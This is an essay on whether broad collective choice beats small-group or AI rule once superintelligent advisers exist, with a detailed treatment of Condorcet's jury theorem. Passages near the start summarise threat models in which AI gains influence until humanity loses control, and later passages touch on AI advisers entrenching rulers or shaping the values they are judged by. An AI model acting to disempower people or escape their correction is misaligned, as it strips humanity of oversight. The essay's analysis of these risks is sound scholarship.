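# Do many deciders find better outcomes than a few? Epistemic arguments for collective choice in a world with superintelligent advisers

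## The question, the arguments and the terms

Epistemic arguments for collective choice are arguments that many people deciding together tend to reach better decisions than a few people would. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", and these arguments rest on the claim that a large public collectively knows or finds out more than a small group. There may also be other reasons for giving everyone a vote. Philosophers have long used epistemic arguments to defend juries, assemblies and elections, but very advanced AI could present a harder case. In one possible future, machines run the economy, the laboratories and most of government, and people are rich and safe but have no say over where their civilisation goes. Whether they have lost anything important depends on what purpose their having a say served.

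*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent human disempowerment as one of three extreme endpoints, beside extinction and irreversible collapse. It means that humanity loses its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of getting it back, though people may survive and prosper. Delegating most decisions to machines does not meet this definition as long as people can still overrule the machines, replace them or revise the arrangement. Disempowerment need not involve a coup. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people. Candidates who refuse the chimpanzees' help lose elections and firms that refuse it fall behind, so the chimpanzees gain influence even where everybody knows the risk. He thinks something similar may apply to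 capable AI.

It matters that the people in this case are comfortable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a harsher version, in which AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in a wealthy economy. People can object to that without a theory of democracy, but they disagree about the version without poverty. One commenter in a forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* considers a world where less than 1% of income goes to humans, who nevertheless live well, and finds it "OK". By contrast, the comfortable population has lost control as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines it at the scale of humanity: the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine which future people live in.

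### Two readings of humanity's potential

The disagreement depends on a word in a well-known definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and what Ord calls a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime rules everywhere and nobody can ever remove it.

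Humanity's potential can be understood in two ways. On the outcome-centred reading, it is the value of the futures humanity could reach, whoever chooses among them. On the choice-centred reading, a future fulfils humanity's potential only if humanity chose it. The rich and powerless population has lost its potential on the choice-centred reading, however pleasant its members' lives are, but may have lost nothing on the outcome-centred one.

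Ord's words give some support to each view. He describes potential as what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human" (reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*), which sounds choice-centred. He also proposes a "long reflection", a period after the great dangers have passed in which humanity would consider what it truly desires. But Ord says the reflection's purpose is to compare the available futures and judge which is best, and this suggests that some futures are better before anyone has chosen them. He deliberately left the matter partly open, and Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his decision not to define precisely how the set of possible futures determines potential.

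The same post lists some of Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia". In one, people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. Humanity wrecks its potential by choosing this future. The example shows that someone who cares about choice still has to care about choosing well. It doesn't refute the choice-centred reading, which requires choice but doesn't treat it as sufficient.

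Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the outcome-centred reading its most exact form. She considers three ways of making "potential" precise. It might be the value of the best future that remains possible. Her counterexample is a global dictatorship that is almost certain to last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of falling: the best possible future has survived, and yet the takeover looks like an existential catastrophe. Potential might instead be the value to expect if humanity follows the best possible course. This excludes too much, because many of the feared scenarios are frightening precisely because nobody expects humanity to act that well. What remains is plain expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C then counts as an existential catastrophe if

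E(V) − E(V, given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V, given X)]

where V is the value of how things turn out, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction; Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable. Her preferred version of "given C" counts only what C would bring about, so that merely discovering a catastrophe is not a second catastrophe.

In an invented example, extinction has a value of 0, humanity's present prospects have a value of 100 and α is 50%. A transfer of all decisions to machines is then an existential catastrophe if it lowers the prospects to 30, a serious loss but not an existential catastrophe if it lowers them to 80, and an enormous gain if it raises them to 140. The inequality has no term for who decides. Greaves also accepts that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by some other kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial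 point of view, provided that the newcomers had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter.

On this reading, a good outcome requires more than survival. Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, equates the value of the future with the area under a curve that plots humanity's value at each moment, so a long, mediocre future can be worth far less than a long, excellent one. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that making good futures better may deserve priority over avoiding near-term catastrophe. It is uncertain how likely people are to find the excellent futures. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares them to a small, distant island in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* and examines whether humanity would reach them through moral agreement or through trade between people who disagree.

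Critics distrust this whole approach. *Democratising Risk* traces the early study of existential risk to a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare) and strong longtermism, in which failing to realise enormous future value is itself a catastrophe. The criticism is strong against people who hold all three views. The outcome-centred reading doesn't require all three, because V can include justice, knowledge or even self-government as one good among several. It does rule out treating human choice as a condition that every good future must meet.

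If the choice-centred reading is right, humanity should keep the decision even when someone else would decide better, and no finding about the accuracy of crowds could overturn that. If the outcome-centred reading is right, giving everyone a say is a means whose worth depends largely on the results, so the case for it needs evidence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that aligned AI (AI whose aims fit ours) could do better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. This argument depends heavily on the AI being aligned. Even so, defenders of broad choice who accept the outcome-centred reading can't rely on a right to decide and have to argue that futures steered by people at large tend to turn out better, which is a factual claim that could be false.

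### Where the arguments come from

Epistemic democracy is a family of views on which democracy is valuable at least partly because it can reach correct or good decisions. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, dates its modern form to the 1980s. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that voting results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal any popular will. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, and separately Joshua Cohen, replied in 1986 that a vote can be evidence. On Cohen's account, voters state beliefs about what would serve the common good and adjust them in light of what others think. He therefore needed a procedure-independent standard, a test of whether a decision is good that does not depend on how it was made.

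Aristotle, in the *Politics*, compares the many to a feast with many contributors, which may be better than one that a single person pays for. Each person brings some share of goodness and practical wisdom, and in judging a poem, some people appreciate one part and some another. This idea is the source of arguments from cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Hélène Landemore built the best-known modern version in *Democratic Reason* (2013), using a theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page on when a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best ones.

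The French mathematician Condorcet introduced the second family of arguments, the jury theorems, in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and the voters err independently, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann defend and extend this reasoning in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018).

A third family of arguments is based on what people know about their own lives and what they learn by trying things. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that free discussion exposes error. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, wrote in 1927 that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, and he saw democracy as a form of shared inquiry whose results people keep revising. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the facts an economy runs on,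 because they are dispersed among millions of people. His remedy was market prices rather than votes. The same reasoning supports distributed discovery, in which many people or communities try different things and copy what works.

This ancestry lends the arguments less authority than it seems to. As Schwartzberg points out, hardly anyone in the history of political thought defended epistemic democracy without reservation. Aristotle may have been examining other people's opinion rather than giving his own. Mill wanted extra votes for graduates and members of the educated professions, and no vote for people who could not read or do sums, or who received poor relief. His plan leans towards epistocracy, rule by those judged more likely to decide correctly. The philosopher David Estlund, who gave epistocracy its name, rejects it, though he also doubts that Condorcet's theorem can justify democracy.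 In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he defends democracy partly because it tends to do better than chance, and partly because it can be justified to people who reasonably disagree about who is wise.

### Three ways to use a better adviser

These authors all compared people with other people. A superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would change the comparison because it might know more than any expert or crowd. There are three arrangements to compare.

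Under AI rule, the AI's decisions bind without human approval. Under small-group rule with AI advice, one person or a few people make the decisions and consult an AI adviser, which only makes recommendations. Under broad choice with AI advice, the population at large decides, and AI advisers are widely available. Suppose the decision is whether to release a technology that nobody could later withdraw. Under AI rule, the AI decides. Under small-group rule, a president and a few ministers decide after reading the AI's report. Under broad choice, the public decides, by referendum or through representatives, after people have questioned their own AI advisers. AI rule is the most extreme form of epistocracy if the reason for it is the AI's better judgment. Small-group rule need not be epistocracy, because the few may hold power for reasons unrelated to how well they judge.

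The same excellent adviser could serve in all three, so its excellence does not settle who should decide. Estlund makes a related point about human experts, that knowing better than everyone else does not by itself entitle someone to rule. His point concerns legitimacy, so a reader who cares only about outcomes can set it aside. But a simple example shows that the adviser's accuracy does not settle the question for that reader either. Suppose an adviser picks the better option in 90 of 100 two-way decisions. Under AI rule, 90 come out well. If human deciders wrongly reject 2 of the 90 good recommendations and catch 5 of the 10 bad ones, they get 93 right. If they wrongly reject 10 and catch 5, they get 85, which is worse than AI rule.

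The more accurate an AI adviser is, the fewer mistakes it leaves for people to correct. If it is right 99 times in 100, human deciders can correct at most one decision in every 100 and can spoil many. This is the simplest form of the best argument for AI rule. But the calculation gives every mistake equal weight, and a single error that produces lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot in practice reverse, may do more harm than all the others together. It also assumes that the adviser is trying to find what is best for everyone. A ruling clique can ask how to stay in power, and a superb adviser that follows instructions will give it good advice. The calculation does not automatically favour the public either, because a large electorate might reject good advice more often than a small cabinet would.

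Anyone who wants to know whether broad choice earns its place by results therefore has several things to judge, and the order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it:

1. What counts as a better outcome.
2. Whether the conditions of each argument hold in the case at hand: jury theorems, cognitive diversity, dispersed knowledge, parallel experiment.
3. How real crowds and governments have performed.
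4. How much a crowd's judgment can still add to an AI's.
5. Whether people can check the adviser, and how they should use its advice.
6. Which of the three arrangements should hold the final decision.

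## Settling what counts as a better outcome

To find out whether a large public decides better than a small group, we first need a procedure-independent standard, which defines a better decision without reference to who made it or how. Cohen's standard, as Schwartzberg describes it, comes from the philosopher John Rawls. It requires equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and allows economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. We could instead use healthy years of life, or Greaves's expected value with a stated list of goods. Any of these standards will work for the comparison, provided that a decision could fail to meet it even if everybody had voted for that decision.

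In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Hannon separates two claims that people often conflate: that democratic procedures need epistemic value to be legitimate, and that they have it. Epistemic democrats accept both. People who think democracy needs epistemic value but lacks it have a reason to consider epistocracy. People who deny that it needs any can defend democracy as a fair procedure, but the outcome-centred reading rules out that defence.

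### Three kinds of question

Whether a dam will hold is a question about means. The answer depends on what the water, rock and concrete will do, and no vote can change it. A superintelligence could probably answer it better than any team of engineers, although it would still need measurements and would have to estimate if nobody had drilled into the rock. Hannon discusses a similar case from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, in which a town is considering a bridge. Only the bridge's stability matters, and the town engineer has found it stable. A vote on its stability would be pointless and possibly dangerous.

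The correct site for a new clinic depends on what people want or need, including who is ill, how far they can travel and whether they would use the clinic. Residents can be wrong about which site would save the most lives, but a woman who says she would rather travel further to see a doctor she trusts is much harder to correct. An AI could learn a great deal from medical records and bus timetables, and more by asking residents. How much of this knowledge only residents can supply is part of the argument from dispersed knowledge. But they can supply it without making the decision, as when a health authority surveys a district without giving residents a vote.

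Deciding how to use the resources beyond Earth means deciding which goals are worth pursuing. Humanity might fill other star systems with happy people, leave most of those systems untouched, or divide them among groups with different ideals. An AI could describe each future in detail and point out inconsistencies in people's reasons for preferring one. But it could know which future is best only if there is a fact about which one is best.

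Most political decisions mix these kinds. An engineer can establish that a dam will hold, but not that its electricity is worth flooding a valley. Schwartzberg reports the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of a pollution law. The law's success depends partly on measurable consequences, but the public also has to decide whether pollution is a common concern and how much the law matters.

Skill at one kind of question is weak evidence of skill at another. Landemore illustrates the wisdom of groups with a community that works out how to reduce muggings on a bridge. Fuerstein (2019) points out in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* that everybody already agrees fewer muggings would be better, so the example leaves out the conflicts over values that make politics hard. Likewise, an AI's perfect record on dams would be little evidence of good judgment about what to do with the stars.

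### Whether values have correct answers

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, list three uncertainties: whether any reasons for action hold independently of anyone's mind, whether such reasons hold for everybody or only relative to some frame of reference, and whether there is a reliable method of finding them.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that do not depend on what anybody thinks, and a better reasoner may find more of them. Human opinions would still be evidence, because people have thought about morality for a long time, but they would have no special standing. A superintelligence might still fail, since moral facts could exist without any reliable way to discover them. Its answers would also be hard to check. If an AI predicts that a dam will hold, people can eventually see whether it does, but no comparable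 observation would show that a moral claim was right.

On a different view, an outcome is correct if people would endorse it on reflection. Fuerstein finds a version of this view in John Dewey, for whom a political problem begins with lasting dissatisfaction and a proposed reform is a hypothesis about what would relieve it. People test the hypothesis by living with the reform, which succeeds if people across society remain satisfied after informed reflection. Fuerstein's main example is same-sex marriage in the United States, which Americans opposed by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported by 61% to 31% in 2019. He says the arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s, so he credits the shift largely to the experience of living in a society where gay people had more rights. People had been wrong about what they would come to endorse, partly because they held false beliefs, such as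 that the children of same-sex couples would suffer.

Fuerstein thinks this account makes a stronger case against epistocracy than arguments from large numbers do, because no group of experts could represent everyone's grievances and hopes. Experts discussing a universal basic income, for instance, may think about lost wages but overlook the purpose and company people found in work. This is a good argument against relying on a group of economists, but a weaker one against relying on a superintelligence that has talked at length with every worker. If people's views are only evidence of what they would endorse, a good enough forecaster might eventually be able to predict that with little more input from them.

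But if living with a policy changes what people value, the same population might endorse different things depending on what it tries first. There would then be no single endorsement to forecast, and an AI that chose the order in which people tried policies would help set the standard they later used to judge it. This is a reason to protect people's freedom to reflect, hear criticism and change course, and perhaps to let them choose which policies to try. It doesn't show that every decision needs a popular vote. Fuerstein sets aside general objections to Dewey, and notes that we would still need to consult widely if we measured outcomes by happiness or autonomy instead.

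There may also be no moral facts of either sort. In that case, no person, majority or AI could be better than another at finding the right answer, because there would be none. People with different values could still bargain, which matters to the later question of who should make the final decision.

Someone who can't tell which of these views is true still has to act. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule that MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord defend, called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which scores each option under each moral theory, weights the scores by each theory's probability, and selects the option with the highest total. In an invented example, settling the galaxy scores 10 and preserving it scores 6 under a theory with a probability of 60%, while settling scores −20 and preserving scores 8 under a rival theory with a probability of 40%. Settling gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20)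 = −2, and preserving gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8, so the rule selects preserving even though the more probable theory favours settling. An AI could apply this rule without an election, but the result depends on the probabilities and on putting both theories' scores on one scale, and people who disagree about the galaxy may well disagree about those too.

### Experts, the public and the values of an AI

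Steingrüber and Baum apply these doubts to AI alignment. They distinguish the technical problem of making a system obey constraints from the normative problem of deciding what the constraints should be. Training methods address only the technical problem. In constitutional AI, for example, developers train a system on a list of principles, which either moral experts or the public could write.

Steingrüber and Baum consider two instrumental grounds, or grounds based on results, for letting the affected people decide. The first is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Defenders would have to show that people end up better off when they decide, and explain cases where voters seem to have acted against their own interests. The second is the jury theorem, but Steingrüber and Baum point out that epistocrats can use it too, by letting only experts vote. If a thousand experts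 are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is almost certain to be right. The theorem is therefore a reason to consult many competent people, but not a reason to consult everyone.

The epistemic argument for collective choice requires that there be a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, because uncertainty about whether such answers exist is part of the motivation for the democratic approach. The tension seems manageable, because someone can doubt that there is a right answer and still prefer the method most likely to find it if there is one.

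Steingrüber and Baum also consider a non-instrumental argument, which concerns coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat and people have no other practical way to shop, whoever set its values is coercing them. A democratic decision might make this legitimate where an expert's decision would not. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this settles the matter. Experts could avoid coercion by ensuring people can switch to differently aligned assistants. The democratic process also needs justifying, since some people may reasonably reject its rules, and what everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate an AI. They favour mixtures of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies. On the outcome-centred reading, coercion is one harm to weigh against others, so this argument would not decide the case alone even if it succeeded.

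### Objections to an independent standard

Some critics think the idea of correct political decisions is confused or dangerous. *The Epistemic Aims of Democracy* (Siscoe 2023) collects several of their objections. Hannah Arendt held that claims to truth shut down the debate that politics consists of, and Rawls found them needlessly divisive. Others say that policies can be effective or ineffective but never true. Epistemic democrats reply that they only need a standard of correctness. The claim that a policy avoids a famine can be true even if it makes no sense to call the policy itself true.

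The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson go further and deny that most political disputes have a fact to discover. But they also defend democracy by how effectively its institutions gather and assess information, and Schwartzberg replies that this replaces truth with causal effectiveness as the standard. She would rather drop the independent standard and value democracy for treating citizens as equal judges. Her view may explain well why citizens should obey the law, but it gives readers who care about outcomes no standard for comparing them.

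Peter's "authority dilemma" is harder to answer. If somebody knows which decisions are correct, we could follow that person and skip the vote. If nobody knows, it's unclear how anyone could tell that democracy tends to get them right. Hannon suggests testing decision procedures on questions whose answers are less controversial, studying small groups of citizens who deliberate under controlled conditions, and asking whether decisions improve on what came before. All three are sensible for decisions about dams and clinics, but the inference from uncontroversial cases is much less reliable when the question is the ultimate use of the galaxy.

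In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund sets a deliberately modest standard. He acknowledges the worry that demanding correct answers will hand power to a wise elite, but argues that part of democracy's value lies in applying intelligence to political problems. He says fairness alone can't explain why we vote, because flipping a coin is also fair. He therefore requires a procedure to do better than chance and to be the best of those that all reasonable citizens could accept. To avoid disputes about the good, he judges procedures mainly by how well they prevent six disasters, which Fuerstein lists as war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide.

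This list is a useful minimum, since its items are serious harms on nearly every view of a good future. But doing better than chance is too weak a standard when the alternative might be a superintelligent adviser. A public that is right 55% of the time passes Estlund's test but does far worse than a decider who is right 90% of the time. Estlund's theory excludes the better decider through its requirement of acceptability to all reasonable citizens, which is not a claim about outcomes.

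Siscoe surveys other epistemic aims that philosophers have given democracy, including evidence, intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, and epistemic justice, which includes not disbelieving people because of their race or sex. Hannon argues in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2019) that deliberation is valuable because it helps people to understand each other, a good that does not primarily aim at truth. There is some evidence that deliberation can increase empathy. In one experiment that Siscoe describes, small groups with mixed opinions became more empathetic towards outsiders, though they had trained moderators and rules for respectful discussion.

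Where evidence and open-mindedness matter because they lead to better policies, these accounts still depend on an independent standard. Where they matter for their own sake, they are among the goods that make a future better, and they support broad choice only if it produces more of them than the alternatives do. An AI government could also organise moderated discussions, though keeping people interested might be harder if nothing depended on their conclusions.

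### When the choice becomes its own evidence

Suppose a referendum decides to leave most of the galaxy uninhabited. A defender of broad choice calls this a good outcome because the people chose it, and then cites it as evidence that referendums produce good outcomes. By this test, every referendum produces a good outcome, and so would every dictator's decision if "good" meant "what the dictator chose".

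Coleman and Ferejohn's reply to Riker avoids this circle because, as Schwartzberg explains, they did not think that a vote makes something the popular will. Rousseau likewise thought that a citizen who loses a vote should conclude that he was mistaken about the general will. That makes sense only if the general will does not depend on the vote, in which case the majority can be mistaken about it too.

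The defender may reply that being chosen is what makes a future good. This is a respectable position, but it is the choice-centred reading, and the argument is no longer about whether the public decides well. *Can Truth (or Problem-Solving) Do More for Democracy?*, by Serrano Zamora, discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who denies that truth or good outcomes should justify democratic procedures and instead justifies them on intrinsic grounds. She avoids circular reasoning because she doesn't offer the results as evidence.

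Readers who focus on outcomes and count self-government as one of the goods need to set its weight in advance. Large enough gains in health, knowledge or safety could still outweigh it.

Questions about what people want need more care, because there the choice helps make the answer right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the site of a ballpark should depend on people's preferences, while questions about rights have correct answers whatever people prefer. Even with the ballpark, voters can choose a site, find the traffic unbearable and wish they had chosen the other one. Their regret is evidence against the decision. Later satisfaction would be evidence for it, but much weaker evidence if the decision had also shaped what they were able to want. If a society settles the galaxy according to one ideal and brings up every later generation to admire that ideal, their approval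 is weak evidence that the first generation chose well.

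## Testing the jury-theorem argument

In its exact form, Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a choice between two options. It assumes that all voters have the same competence, meaning the same probability of picking the better option, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that voters judge independently, so that one voter's error makes another's no more likely, and that they vote sincerely, for the option they believe is better. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

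For an odd number of voters n with competence p, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

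When p is above one half, larger groups do better because adding two voters to a group of any size is more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one. The new voters can change the result only if the group was about to decide by a single vote, and only if both vote against its majority. When a group grows from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the probability of correcting a wrong decision is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144, and the probability of overturning a right one is 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the gain in accuracy from 60% to 64.8%.

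The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. In a large group, the share of voters who are right is almost always close to p. With 10,001 voters, it typically differs from p by about half a percentage point. If p is 0.51, the expected share is two such deviations above one half, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If p is 0.49, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. With a million voters, a competence of only 0.501 is enough for the majority to be right 98% of the time. A very large electorate can therefore look almost infallible even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but this result depends on voters really having that advantage and on the theorem's other conditions holding.

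### More than two options

A vote between two clinic sites can find the better of the two, but the jury theorem doesn't help if a third site would save more lives and nobody put it on the ballot. In that case, whoever draws up the ballot may matter more than the voters. One sign of this problem is that the result changes when somebody adds, removes or rewords an option.

*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) extended the theorem to plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. Each voter's chance of choosing the best option no longer has to exceed one half, only their chance of choosing any particular worse one. Suppose each voter picks the best of three sites with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. Most voters are then wrong, yet among 1,000 independent voters the best site comes first more than 99.9% of the time. This removes the restriction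 to two options, but the best option still has to be on the list.

Estlund raised a subtler difficulty, the "disjunction problem", which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) illustrate with bridges in *Jury Theorems*. Voters could choose between a road bridge and a footbridge, or between one exact design (a road bridge with two lanes, plants and no street lights) and every other possible bridge. Even if the exact design is best, few voters are likely to think so, because such a specific answer seems improbable. Their competence may then be far below one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this happens only when the options differ greatly in how specific they are. A voter who always rejects very specific options will also be right most of the time, since such options are seldom correct. But being right on average helps little when the improbable option is the one that matters. The practical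 remedy is to put options of similar specificity on the ballot.

### Competence

An election result is some evidence of the voters' competence. Goodin points out that if votes are independent and 60% of a large electorate chose one of two options, average competence on that question must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4. To tell which, an observer needs other evidence, such as how the same electorate did on similar questions whose answers later became clear.

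One theoretical argument is that competence below one half should be rare, because people who discovered that they were usually wrong could reverse all their judgments and become usually right. This is plausible for a weather forecaster, who learns every evening whether it rained, but much weaker for voters facing a decision that nobody has made before, because they have no record of errors to learn from. Whether real voters are ignorant or biased enough to fall below one half is an empirical question.

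The assumption of equal competence causes more trouble for defenders of broad choice. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time decides alone, and then two people who are each right 60% of the time join her, all with equal votes. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, which is better than the average member but much worse than the expert. It would take about 40 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time to match her. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) describes how, under independence, the majority typically outperforms its average member but only sometimes its best one.

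Mathematicians have found several repairs, though they preserve different parts of the theorem. If everyone's competence exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount, or if average competence settles at a value above one half, a sufficiently large group is still almost certain to be right. But adding a particular group of weaker voters can make things worse along the way. To recover the claim that larger groups are always better, one can draw the members of every group at random from the same population. A larger group then has no tendency to contain worse people. This fits a comparison between a small citizens' jury and a large one, but it doesn't fit a comparison between a selected cabinet and the public. (Giving better judges more votes is a further possibility, which changes the voting rule.)

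Another response is that nobody may know who the better judges are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of excluding citizens without a university education. They might be at least as competent as graduates, and excluding them could make decisions worse. If we cannot tell which voters are more competent, we should expect a larger group to do better. This argument does not apply where track records show who judges better, as they might for engineers who predict whether dams will hold.

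Competence may also depend on the size of the group. Voters in a huge electorate have less reason to study the question because each vote matters less, and a fixed budget for informing voters leaves less to spend on each. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that large groups can still converge on the right answer as competence declines, if it doesn't decline too quickly. With independent votes, the margin by which a voter's chance of being right exceeds one half has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n. If the margin fell from 0.01 among 10,001 voters to 0.001 among a million, the majority would be just as reliable, but if it fell to 0.0001, the majority would be right only about 58% of the time.

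### Independence

Secret ballots stop people from copying one another's votes, but they do not make errors independent. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses. If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that a witness was misleading, and therefore that other jurors are wrong too. A shared language, a shared method or a hot courtroom can have the same effect. The sign of such dependence is that members err on the same questions, so the group gets some questions right and others wrong by equally wide margins.

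Even a slight correlation between votes can make a majority much less reliable. Suppose every pair of voters has a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a study of two people. The share of correct votes among 10,001 people then varies as much as it would among only 99 independent voters. If each voter is right 51% of the time and the share roughly follows a bell curve, the majority is right about 58% of the time, compared with 98% if the votes were independent. Doubling the electorate barely helps, because the correlation keeps the variation above a minimum however many people vote.

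Pivato's main theorem shows that this problem disappears in large populations if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. A suitable voting rule then almost always gives the right answer. Covariance measures how much two people's errors move together, and the average is taken over all pairs. If each person influences only 100 acquaintances, that is a tenth of all possible connections in a town of 1,000 people. In a country of 10 million it is one in 100,000, so the average covariance is close to zero. The result applies to majority voting, plurality voting and the averaging of numerical estimates. It still holds when people discuss the question and repeatedly move their opinions towards those of their neighbours, provided that no individual becomes too influential.

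This repair works well for gossip between neighbours, but it doesn't help where the whole population watches the same broadcast or relies on the same scientific study, because the number of connected pairs then grows as fast as the total number of pairs. An opinion leader whom everyone copies creates the same difficulty, and Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to translate this kind of influence into ordinary measures of correlation. Pivato cites an earlier result by Dietrich and Christian List showing that if all voters draw on a few unreliable sources, even a vast population cannot be more reliable than those sources.

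### Sincere voting

People who want the group to be right may still have a reason to vote against their own judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann's review, *Jury Theorems*, describes a jury of eleven in which one juror has private information that suggests guilt. Her vote matters only if the other ten are split five to five. But in that case five jurors presumably have information that points to innocence, and adding her evidence makes the balance only six to five for guilt, which is too little to convict. She therefore votes to acquit. If every juror reasoned this way, the jury would acquit unanimously even when all of them had evidence of guilt.

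The unanimous acquittal is not a stable outcome, because her reasoning assumed that the others were voting sincerely. Some strategic voting can still remain, and it would show up as a gap between ballots and private opinions. Changing the number of votes needed for conviction can make honest voting rational again. Pivato also reports Andrew McLennan's theorem that when voters share the aim of a correct decision, no individual has a reason to depart from whatever pattern of voting gives the group its best chance of being right. In a national election, strategic voting of this kind seems a minor worry, because a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive that even a slight preference for honesty outweighs the expected benefit of voting strategically.

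Self-interest is a more serious departure from the theorem. Voters may choose what is best for themselves rather than what they believe is best for everyone. Other jury theorems show that a large majority can still identify which option serves most people, even though individuals sometimes misjudge their own interests. But that option may not be the better one. If a policy gives 60 people one extra healthy year each and takes five healthy years from each of 40 others, a perfectly informed and self-interested majority will adopt it, even though the group loses 140 healthy years overall.

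### Why the conditions conflict

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that realistic attempts to secure either independence or competence tend to undermine the other, so a defender of broad choice may not be able to establish the two assumptions one at a time.

Across all the criminal cases that might come before a jury, jurors are probably right more often than wrong, so the competence assumption is plausible. But the independence assumption fails, because some cases contain misleading evidence that causes many jurors to err together. One standard repair is to consider guilty and innocent defendants separately. This removes the dependence that arises when guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, or the reverse, but not the dependence due to shared witnesses, laboratory results and everything else the jurors have in common.

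To remove all of it, we have to hold the entire situation fixed, including the defendant, the evidence and the courtroom. The remaining differences between jurors, such as who slept badly and who missed a detail, may well be independent. But the jurors may no longer be competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. A juror is likely to convict, and will be right only by accident, such as by failing to pay attention to the recording. Competence is then below one half, so a larger jury is more likely than a smaller one to reach the wrong verdict.

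Condorcet's theorem needs the independence and competence assumptions to hold for the same probabilities, but independence is plausible when we look at one fully described case, while competence is plausible when we average over many cases. Both could hold together in a world where evidence never misleads most people, though in realistic decisions it sometimes does. The theorem reaches the unrealistic conclusion that huge groups are infallible because it assumes both.

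In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) replace the competence assumption with a weaker one, "tendency to competence". Voters may be worse than a coin flip in some cases, but they must be at least as likely to be better than one by the same amount. For instance, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as probable as a competence of 0.3. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups are more reliable if votes are also independent within each case, and they describe large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

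The proof relies on the fact that, whatever the size of the group, its majority is right in a 0.3 case exactly as often as it is wrong in a 0.7 case. Enlarging the group therefore raises its accuracy in the 0.7 cases by as much as it lowers it in the 0.3 cases. If the 0.7 cases are more common, the group becomes more accurate overall. But the majority does not approach certainty, because the misleading 0.3 cases remain however large the group gets.

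An average competence above one half is not enough to satisfy even the weaker assumption. Suppose each voter has a 95% chance of being right on easy questions, which make up 45% of cases, and a 45% chance on hard questions, which make up the other 55%. One voter is right 67.5% of the time, a majority of 101 only about 54%, and a huge electorate about 45%. On the hard questions, each voter does slightly worse than a coin toss, so a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Anyone using the theorem to defend a referendum should therefore ask whether voters are slightly more likely to be wrong than right on that type of question, because a good average across all questions does not rule this out.

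### The reliability ceiling

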